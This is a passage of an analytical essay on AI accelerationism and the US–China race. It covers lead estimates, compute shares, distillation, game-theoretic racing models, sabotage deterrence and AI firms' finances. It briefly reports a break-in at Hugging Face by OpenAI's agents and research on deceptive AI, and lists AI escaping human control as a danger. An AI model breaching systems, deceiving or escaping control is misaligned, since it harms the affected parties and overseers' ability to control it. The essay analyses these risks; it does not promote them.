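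The scheme still helps show that the commercial version of the race belongs to the replacement doctrine. Sacks's target of 80% of compute in 2030 makes sense if AI will be an important product sold by competing companies. Someone who expects superintelligence before then, and thinks it will settle who rules the world, has little reason to care about market share in 2030. Accelerationists who use the first argument to support selling chips and the second to oppose safety rules are assuming two different futures.

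The dominance and extinction doctrines, by contrast, describe almost the same future. Both hold that superintelligence will arrive soon and be powerful enough to defeat any army. They differ on whether its builders will be able to control it. If they can, being first could be worth nearly everything; otherwise, the first country to build it loses along with all the others.

So the strategic version requires a way to control superintelligence, which its best-known advocate, Aschenbrenner, calls an unsolved problem. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to solve it within four years and disbanded in 2024. He considers the problem solvable, but warns that "things could easily go off the rails" if AI improves very quickly. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, finds that later research on deceptive behaviour in AI weakens the case for his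 optimism. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents weakens it further.

Aschenbrenner answers that a comfortable lead would give America time to make its AI safe. But the leader loses ground while it does that work. If capability doubles every month, a country that spends three months of a six-month lead on safety goes from having 64 times its rival's capability to having eight times. If capability doubles once a year, the same three months reduce the advantage only from 1.4 times to 1.2, but a six-month lead would not have been decisive in the first place. Safety work therefore reduces the advantage most when progress is fast enough that a short lead could be decisive.

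## Whether a lead lasts and whether racing pays

A country can use part of its lead for safety only if the lead is long enough. By December 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese models two to eight months behind the best American ones.

### How far behind China is

Analysts usually measure the American lead by finding the date when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did the same for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI.

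| Source | Models | Lag behind American models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro at release, November 4, 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro on December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

A follower's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a day every day until its next release. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. If each one were 64 days behind at launch, the company would be about five months behind on average, which is closer to the other estimates. All of these figures compare public models, and companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

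News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is less informative. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put it at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) at around 3%. Stanford used ratings from Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. A 2.7% gap on a rating of about 1,500 is 40 points, so people prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. But many people ask easy questions, which two good models answer similarly.

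Harder tests show a wider gap. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on the latest index from the firm Artificial Analysis, while Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65. Kimi ranked fourth in the world on the previous version but fell to twelfth after the firm added more real software engineering, scientific research and unpublished questions. On the scale Raschka used, the same two models score 337 and 368, so Kimi is 8% behind on that scale and 28% behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

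Hacking ability matters most to the strategic version of the race claim, and the best American models had a large lead in it in July. The British and American governments' testing institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) gave Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 a simulated company network to attack in 32 steps. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

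### How much computing power each country has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and puts China's computing power at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips (with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million), or about an eighth of the world's total.

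Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a third estimate, based on customs records and China's own chip production. Since 2022, about 10% of AI compute has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Smuggling may account for a third of China's total. Huawei will probably not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and perhaps 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

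If compute alone determined the gap, China would be further behind than it is. Suppose the cost of training a model of a given ability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed. A country with a seventh of its rival's compute would then need about 1.4 years, or 17 months, to match today's best model (4^1.4 ≈ 7). This assumes that both countries devote the same share of their chips to their best models. Chinese developers are only two to eight months behind, so they must be using their chips better or getting help from elsewhere.

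### How followers catch up

A follower knows that its goal is possible and can often learn how the leader reached it. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, in 2017. In 2025, DeepSeek published a paper describing how it trained its R1 model. Open-weight models save a follower even more work, because it can start from a rival's finished model. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese models.

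Distillation means training a model on a better model's answers, and it works even when the better model's weights are secret. It is cheaper for the follower, which pays for one good answer to a hard problem that the leader's model may have learned to solve only after thousands of failed attempts the leader paid for. The follower still needs chips and skilled staff, and it can copy only what the leader's public model reveals, so distillation is a better way to get close to the leader than to overtake it.

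It is hard to tell how much Chinese companies owe to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which show increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' answers. The practice is legal and common elsewhere. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic blames distillation for China's rapid progress, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

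Better evidence comes from what happened when American companies made distillation harder, which suggests that Chinese developers both copy and invent. The Chinese company Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from an anonymous source, that safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. Z.AI did release a smaller model that month, with a new design that the company says lets it match models about three or four times its size.

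Rivals could also steal a model outright. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cites a cybersecurity scale on which a company at level 5 can stop a determined attack by a powerful state. Experts generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3.

Andreessen has said that once one company proves something can be done, catching up does not seem very hard, even for companies with far fewer resources. This is hard to reconcile with his warning that China could win "global AI dominance". If followers keep catching up, the leader earns extra income for only a few months at a time and has to keep spending to stay ahead. America would also lose much less by slowing down briefly, because it could catch up too. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds that China has dozens of capable developers, so an American company that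 shuts out one of them still faces the rest.

An accelerationist could reply that leaders have made catching up easy by selling access to their best models. A company that kept its best model private and used it to build the next one would leave followers nothing to distil. 祁 suspects that recursive self-improvement is already helping American companies pull away. If so, Andreessen's observation may hold for the past few years but not for the next few.

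### Whether spreading a technology matters more than inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that great powers have risen mainly by spreading new technologies through their economies. He studies general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and have uses in many industries. Suppose AI raises output by 20% wherever firms use it, and firms in the leading country use it in 15% of the economy. That country's output would rise by 3%. If a follower's weaker AI raised output by only 15% but firms used it in half of the economy, the follower's output would rise by 7.5%.

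Ding tests the idea on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain benefited less from its dominance in cotton than from the spread of iron machinery, which its large supply of practically trained mechanics could build and repair. Before the First World War, Germany made most of the world's synthetic dyes and led in chemical science. Yet the United States became the leading economy, because its factories adopted machine tools widely and its colleges trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan made about half of the world's semiconductors, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. It did not, which Ding attributes to American firms outside the electronics industry adopting computers faster.

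Three cases are too few to rule out other causes. America also had a huge domestic market and abundant coal and oil, and Japan suffered a financial crash and an ageing population. Ding's theory also concerns economic growth over decades, so it does not show that a sudden military advantage is impossible. The atomic bomb gave America such an advantage without spreading through the economy. AI might also spread differently from electricity, because an AI that can do an engineer's work would reduce the need to train engineers. This last objection again depends on drop-in workers arriving soon.

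Current adoption figures show no clear winner. Microsoft estimated that 28% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, which put the United States 24th in the world. The United Arab Emirates, which has no frontier developer comparable to the American ones, came first with 64%. Microsoft's estimate for China was roughly one in six, but China's official internet survey had already counted 515 million users in June 2025, more than a third of the population. Microsoft may miss people who use Chinese products, and the official survey may include people who have barely tried them.

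Personal use is also a poor guide to how much firms use AI. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web, though many robots use little AI. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. This could be because Chinese firms use less AI or because they pay less for it. Ding himself has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it.

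If Ding is right, accelerationists have good reason to want hospitals, factories and schools to adopt AI quickly, but less reason to oppose delaying the next frontier model.

### What China is trying to win

In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. More recently it has stressed putting AI to use. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications, and that August the "AI Plus" policy set a target for AI devices and agents to reach 90% of the economy by 2030. A 2025 study for the research organisation RAND by Kyle Chan and colleagues likewise described an industrial policy for chips, models and applications, aimed largely at economic growth.

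Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that China was racing to superintelligence. He thinks American companies and politicians have used the story of a race to argue against regulation, and he fears that the story could provoke a real one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) still found that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

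China's domestic controls on AI are weaker evidence than they seem that it would hold back in a race to superintelligence. Since 2023, developers have had to register public chatbots, submit them to security assessments and make their answers reflect "core socialist values". These rules show that the Communist Party will accept some delay to keep control of what people read. But they do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research, so they would hardly slow a secret effort to build superintelligence.

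Spending is a better sign of national effort. The Next Web reports private investment in AI of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Including state funds would narrow the 23-to-1 ratio, but probably not enough to suggest an all-out Chinese effort.

Several Chinese companies have the same aim as their American rivals. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes China and the United States as racing to build more powerful models even as they voice concern about the risks.

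The Chinese government may also stress applications because it lacks the chips for anything else. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as China's entire AI industry. It would make sense for a government in that position to look for ways to profit from weaker models, whatever it would do with more chips. So despite its present policy, China might join a race if its leaders became convinced that superintelligence was near and would decide who ruled the world. American officials make this more likely by repeatedly telling them so.

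### When racing is the rational choice

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as letting the goal of being first to build AGI determine most of what a country does about AI. A country that holds back can still build AI. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for one country, and the other country's numbers are the same with the roles reversed. Only the ranking of the numbers matters.

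| Belief about racing | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | Its rival races alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning brings dominance, and the danger is small | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing often ends in disaster | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A race between both is worse than losing | 3 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

The first row uses Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's numbers for the accelerationist view and is a prisoner's dilemma. A country that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each country therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 2 when they could have had 3 if both had held back.

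In the second row, racing alone has become less attractive than mutual restraint because a country that wins may lose control of its AI. This is a coordination problem, in which each country does best by making the same choice as its rival. If a country thinks its rival will race with probability p, holding back gives 3(1 − p) on average and racing gives 2(1 − p) + p, so holding back is better when p is below one half. The outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to hold back, so inspections and believable promises could stop the race without changing what either country wants.

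In the third row, holding back is always better, even if the rival races.

American and Chinese leaders may hold different beliefs. If Chinese leaders held the accelerationist belief and American leaders held the second, China would race whether or not America did, and America would then race too. American restraint alone would not prevent this, so America would have to convince Chinese leaders that the danger was real or make racing less rewarding for them.

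### Why more rivals and more information can add danger

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled how much safety competitors give up. Each of n teams has a random skill level, c (between 0 and 1 in the examples here), and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

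Suppose everyone knows how skilled everyone else is, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It prefers that gamble to losing if

s − Δ > s(1 − e).

The leader can prevent this by choosing a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and the same enmity, the chance falls to 40%.

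If no team knows its own skill or any other team's, every team chooses s = 1/(n × e), again up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the average chance of disaster in each case.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams increase the danger because the top two are likely to be closer together. Enmity increases it because the second team will take bigger risks to avoid losing. Information about rivals' positions also increases it, because a team that knows it is close behind knows how little safety it must give up to win, and the leader has to respond.

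The model leaves out treaties, inspections and second chances, so its percentages are not forecasts. It also deals with information about skill, whereas outside evaluators can provide information about whether a company keeps its safety promises, which could help rivals trust each other. The model gives some support to Amodei's wish for a longer American lead, because a leader that is far ahead can be careful with less risk of being overtaken. But this holds only if the leader uses its lead for safety instead of developing AI as fast as possible.

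### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept, at first, that AGI is near and will give its owner the power to dominate everyone else. They argue that a country should still not race, because doing so increases several different dangers:

- AI that escapes human control
- people who use obedient AI to seize power
- a war that a rival starts to avoid being overtaken
- a series of shocks that societies cannot absorb
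- a gradual transfer of power to machines

Technical work on alignment addresses only the first of these dangers. If each of the five had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 23%, and solving alignment completely would reduce it only to 19%. Reducing the rest depends partly on laws, treaties and public debate, which take time however clever AI becomes.

Accelerationists reply, much as Amodei did about the pause requested in 2023, that safety researchers need advanced models to study. But if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. And finding that a model is unsafe is of little use if its developer can't stop without falling behind.

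Rendall and colleagues add that a race could cause a war even if no country ever gained a decisive advantage. Governments can count a rival's missiles but cannot easily judge how capable its AI is, so both sides might expect to win. A country that feared AI was about to expose its submarines or stop its missiles might launch the missiles early in a crisis. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such systems, but a frightened government might launch before finding out whether they work.

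This case against racing is persuasive when a rival is undecided, but less so when the rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a country should do then. Much of their argument therefore depends on whether the country can influence its rival.

### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose deterring rivals through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect others to sabotage the attempt. A rival might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then attack a data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre itself. If every country expects this, none gains by rushing. The paper also suggests building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and agreeing on inspections to prevent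 false alarms.

The threat is more believable because a huge data centre is hard to hide and easy to damage. The threat lowers the reward for racing alone, which can turn the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A government can tell when a nuclear bomb has exploded, and it can still retaliate afterwards. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, and recursive self-improvement looks like ordinary research from outside and has no obvious starting point. METR has already found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, so China could claim today that America had started. An attacker that acted too early might start a war over a system that was never going to dominate anyone. Sabotage would also only delay a developer that had copies of its model elsewhere.

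### If only one side holds back

The best reply to these arguments is that if America holds back alone, it may hand the lead to an autocracy. Amodei wants AI to slow down but takes this risk seriously, and many accelerationists treat it as decisive. A Chinese government with superintelligence could watch its citizens more closely than any state in history, and might be able to force other countries to obey.

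Whether the threat of rule by a foreign autocracy justifies racing depends partly on how bad people think that rule would be compared with extinction. Someone who thinks it would be a tenth as bad should accept one extra percentage point of extinction risk only if racing made it more than ten percentage points less likely. An American victory would not eliminate the risk of autocracy, because the American government might also misuse its power.

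Whether a lead lasts also depends on how much America slows down and how much of China's progress is its own. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer separate what China could do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from America through distillation, smuggling and spying. They ask what the gap would become if American companies slowed down together.

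If America leads by seven months and halves its speed, while China keeps advancing as fast as America used to, China catches up after 14 months. If the lead is three months, China catches up after six. But if half of China's progress comes from American models and chips, and it loses that help, China also moves at half speed and never catches up. Nobody has measured well how much of China's progress depends on this help, though Z.AI's delay suggests that the share is more than trivial. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because companies can do something about it.

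The reply is therefore a strong argument against a long American halt but a much weaker one against a slowdown that uses up only part of the lead. Lifland thinks safety work needs many years, which is longer than any lead analysts have measured, so America would need China's agreement to spend that long on it.

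## How the beliefs shape what companies do

Whether America slows AI development depends first on a handful of companies, whose managers have to act on their beliefs about the technology long before anyone can test those beliefs. Executives sometimes say which belief led to a decision. More often, outsiders infer the belief from the decision, which is risky because ordinary commercial motives could have led to the same choice.

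The founding of OpenAI is one of the clearest cases, because it grew out of a belief that AI was inevitable. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk, in an email later released in a lawsuit between them, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". That December they announced OpenAI, which became a competitor to Google.

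### Why a company builds before the customers arrive

Large data centres take years to plan and build, so a company has to order them before it knows how much AI its customers will buy. Suppose a group of data centres costs $100 billion, and there is a 30% chance that demand for AI will be enormous. If demand is weak, the data centres bring in only $30 billion.

The right choice depends on how much latecomers earn. In a winner-takes-all market with enormous demand, the first company to build earns $600 billion and latecomers earn nothing. In a shared market, the early builder earns $350 billion and a latecomer earns $300 billion. The table gives the expected profit in billions of dollars.

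| Belief about the market | Build now | Wait, and build only if demand is enormous |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 0.3 × 600 + 0.7 × 30 − 100 = 101 | 0 |
| Latecomers do well | 0.3 × 350 + 0.7 × 30 − 100 = 26 | 0.3 × (300 − 100) = 60 |

A company that expects a winner-takes-all market should build now, even with a 70% chance of losing $70 billion, because building pays as long as the chance of enormous demand is above about 12%. If it expects latecomers to do well, it should wait.

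Rivals can make the same calculation. Suppose several equally strong companies build, and the losers' data centres also bring in only $30 billion. Two companies would each still expect to gain about $15 billion, but three would each expect to lose $13 billion. All three will still build if each is overconfident and thinks it has an even chance of winning.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has explicitly linked the company's spending to his beliefs about AI. He said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that building too slowly was the bigger risk, because superintelligence might arrive before Meta was ready.

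For Amazon and Google, the link between these beliefs and what the companies do is only an inference. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Amazon's managers telling analysts in October that AI was a "once in a lifetime opportunity", and that spreading the cost over 25 years would have been more convenient but was not possible. The paper also counts how often each company mentioned superintelligence, and finds no mentions by Amazon or Google. Much of what they are building serves existing demand, as Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year.

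### Spending and borrowing in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The table shows Fitzgerald's figures for their planned investment over the whole year, and their free cash flow, which is the money left after running costs and investment. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

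| Company | Planned for 2026, as of January | Planned for 2026, as of October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | −33.5 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 | 18.6 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 | −26.1 |

The cash-flow figures come from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, which also reports that the credit-rating agency S&P expects six of the biggest builders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that Microsoft can still fund its spending from its own income, while some rivals increasingly have to raise money from investors.

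Much of that money is debt. Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than twice the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion.

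The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of November 26, 2026 describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when a supplier funds its own customers. Nvidia, for example, has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, which both use its chips. If AI revenue disappoints, Nvidia could lose orders and the value of its investments at the same time. The Bank thinks such connections make trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

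Borrowing also makes the belief in fast growth harder to give up. A company that built with spare cash can change its mind and accept a loss, but one that borrowed has to keep paying interest. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry seriously slows down, so a slowdown would now hurt lenders and builders as well as AI developers.

### Replacing workers, releasing sooner and giving models away

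Mechanize has based its product on its founders' belief in full automation. It builds simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. A model might get a simulated computer with email, files and a programming task, and software marks the result. AI developers pay for such environments because good ones are hard to make.

When Mechanize's founders announced the company in April 2025, they measured its potential market by the wages people earn, which they put at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and more than $60 trillion worldwide. Other companies make similar calculations without sharing Mechanize's determinism. Karpf notes that Anthropic was promoting a potential market of $30 trillion before it sold shares to the public. A figure that large makes sense only if AI does much of the work people are now paid to do.

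A company might aim to replace workers for ordinary business reasons, even if its managers did not think full automation was inevitable. If an AI assistant makes a worker on $60,000 a year 15% more productive, it is worth about $9,000 a year to the employer. An AI that does the whole job for $15,000 a year saves $45,000.

Competition has also changed release dates. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman posted that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". That April the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check new models for dangers, compared with months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competitive pressure. But this pressure does not always lead to a release. OpenAI decided to shelve a model in September 2026.

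The choice between open-weight and closed models follows companies' interests more closely than their stated beliefs. Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, partly because Meta did not sell access to its models and so lost little by giving them away. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. He cited safety, but Meta was also spending heavily to reach superintelligence and had more to lose. In August 2025, OpenAI, which had kept its best language models closed for years, released two open-weight models. Altman said he wanted the world to build on American technology based on democratic values. He may well have meant it, but free Chinese models were also winning over developers.

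### What Andreessen Horowitz funds

Andreessen Horowitz has invested in developers of frontier models, including OpenAI, Musk's xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. It has also backed Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, and Cursor, a coding start-up. A separate practice, American Dynamism, funds companies that serve national interests, such as the weapons maker Anduril.

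Partners at Andreessen Horowitz justify the firm's AI investments with accelerationist claims. When the firm raised $15 billion in January 2026, Ben Horowitz wrote that its mission was to make sure America won the next hundred years of technology. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024), he and Marc Andreessen argued that start-ups needed protection from regulations that only large companies could afford to follow. The first argument doesn't cover the firm's investment in Mistral, which is French, and the second doesn't cover its investment in OpenAI, which is a large company.

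A venture fund's finances also favour speed and risk. Suppose a fund puts $100 million into each of ten companies. If nine fail and one grows thirtyfold, the fund's $1 billion becomes $3 billion. The fund cannot lose more than it invested, however much damage a company does to other people. A fund with stakes in several competing developers also gains when the whole field grows quickly, whichever developer wins. A venture firm's interests therefore closely match the accelerationists' claims about prosperity and freedom from constraint, although this does not show whether the interests or the beliefs came first.

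### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic began selling shares to the public on November 19, 2026. It raised a record $81.3 billion in the offering and another $26 billion privately (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). The shares were sold at $83 in the offering and opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion (Huamani, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026).

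The new shareholders have little formal power to make Anthropic hurry. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profits against its mission and the interests of the people it affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the directors. The founders share control of special stock that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

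Shareholders who want more caution can do little either. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, points out that outsiders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year. A tenth of the whole company was worth $175 billion on the first day. The founders could also dissolve the trust if all seven agreed and a majority of voting shareholders approved.

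The share price is a more likely source of pressure. NPR puts the employees' combined holdings at an estimated $232 billion, or an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 people. A 5% fall in the price would cost the average employee about $2 million on paper. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that founders and employees might side against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model.

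Amodei says the money instead makes Anthropic better able to wait. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he promised at the listing. Sharma suggests testing such promises by asking whether a company could afford a 90-day delay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has the figures for a rough answer. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, so its costs were about $15 billion. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing. It could have paid for 90 days without any revenue, and a delayed model would not stop customers from paying for the current ones.

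A longer slowdown would be harder to afford. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can use those chips to serve customers while it delays training, but it needs customers to keep wanting its models. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the promises to slow down had already unsettled some customers.

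Mowshowitz also finds in the filing that Anthropic's plan depends on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This explicitly ties its business plan to the belief in recursive self-improvement. Companies list even remote risks in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning there is weak evidence that managers fear the risk. A statement of strategy is better evidence, since misleading investors is illegal.

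Anthropic's safety rules also address the belief that others will build AI anyway. Sharma explains that the chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals creating similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must both approve. This safeguard is sensible because a company can use that argument to excuse almost anything.

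Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but eleven days after the listing the company postponed its next big training run without waiting for its rivals. Its share price rose that day, so it has not yet had to choose between slowing down and satisfying its shareholders. On the day of the listing, Amodei had compared AI's recent acceleration to a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour, can now go 200, and chooses 90. In that comparison, Anthropic would still move 50% faster than before, even after choosing to hold back.

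OpenAI, by contrast, planned to stay private. In September Altman called a listing "ill-advised", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). Staying private spares OpenAI the pressure of a daily share price, but its investors still want a return.

### Whether interests drive the beliefs

*The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) calls the argument about China "a self-serving con". Chris Hyams used to run the job site Indeed and sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a political fundraising group that supports limits on AI. He argues that the loudest advocates of speed profit from it, that China is far behind in compute, and that an administration truly afraid of China would not sell it advanced chips. He thinks accelerationists turned to the argument about China because "delay is murder" had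 failed to persuade voters.

The financial ties are real, but Hyams's account of the timing doesn't fit Andreessen, who called China the greatest danger in his June 2023 essay, four months before he compared delay to murder. Selling chips to China doesn't prove bad faith either, because it is consistent with the commercial version of the race, in which the goal is market share. Andreessen's remark that officials became friendlier to technology companies when he mentioned China supports Hyams better. It shows that Andreessen knew the argument was useful, though he could still have believed it.

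In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported pacing AI development. Their support for limits on their own companies could reflect their beliefs, but it could also serve their interests. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, thinks slower progress at the frontier would protect the leading companies from competitors. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports the older charge that Anthropic does "doom marketing", advertising its products by calling them dangerous. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing.

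Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain as marketing. The company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon declared the company a security risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company still expected the fight to put off some customers. The refusal shows that Anthropic will give up some business for a principle, although that principle concerned how people use AI, not how fast companies develop it.

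Many believers held their views before they could profit from them. Amodei entered the field in 2014 and was working on AI's dangers by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic. Erdil and Besiroglu published their paper on explosive growth two years before they started Mechanize. Altman's email to Musk is especially good evidence because he wrote it privately, before OpenAI existed. In these cases, people's beliefs seem to have led them to their financial interests. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to start AI companies, and investors are more likely to fund them.

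But these people believed early on that AI would be powerful, not that it should be unconstrained. Altman wrote in 2015 that governments should regulate the development of superhuman AI. In May 2025, while running a leading AI company, he told the Senate that requiring official approval before releases would be "disastrous". In September 2026 he supported pacing. The first change suited his interests, but the second did not obviously suit them. Plausibly, people usually form beliefs about what AI can do before they have money at stake, and money more easily influences their views about how fast to build it.

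Public statements cannot show whether conviction or financial interest drives support for acceleration, because a sincere believer and a cynic with shares would say much the same things. Researchers could instead compare what people say before and after their financial stakes change. Anthropic's employees, for example, can now sell shares. If those who sell most of their holdings become much keener on slowing down than similar colleagues who keep theirs, money was probably shaping their opinions. Internal documents would also help if they showed executives doubting the race with China in private while warning about it in public.

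The best evidence that beliefs shape companies' decisions would come from cases where belief and profit clearly conflict. For example, an accelerationist investment firm might oppose a subsidy that would enrich the companies it has invested in but slow the field. Anthropic might hold back a model for safety reasons even as a rival overtook it and Anthropic's share price fell.

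## How the beliefs shape government policy and elections

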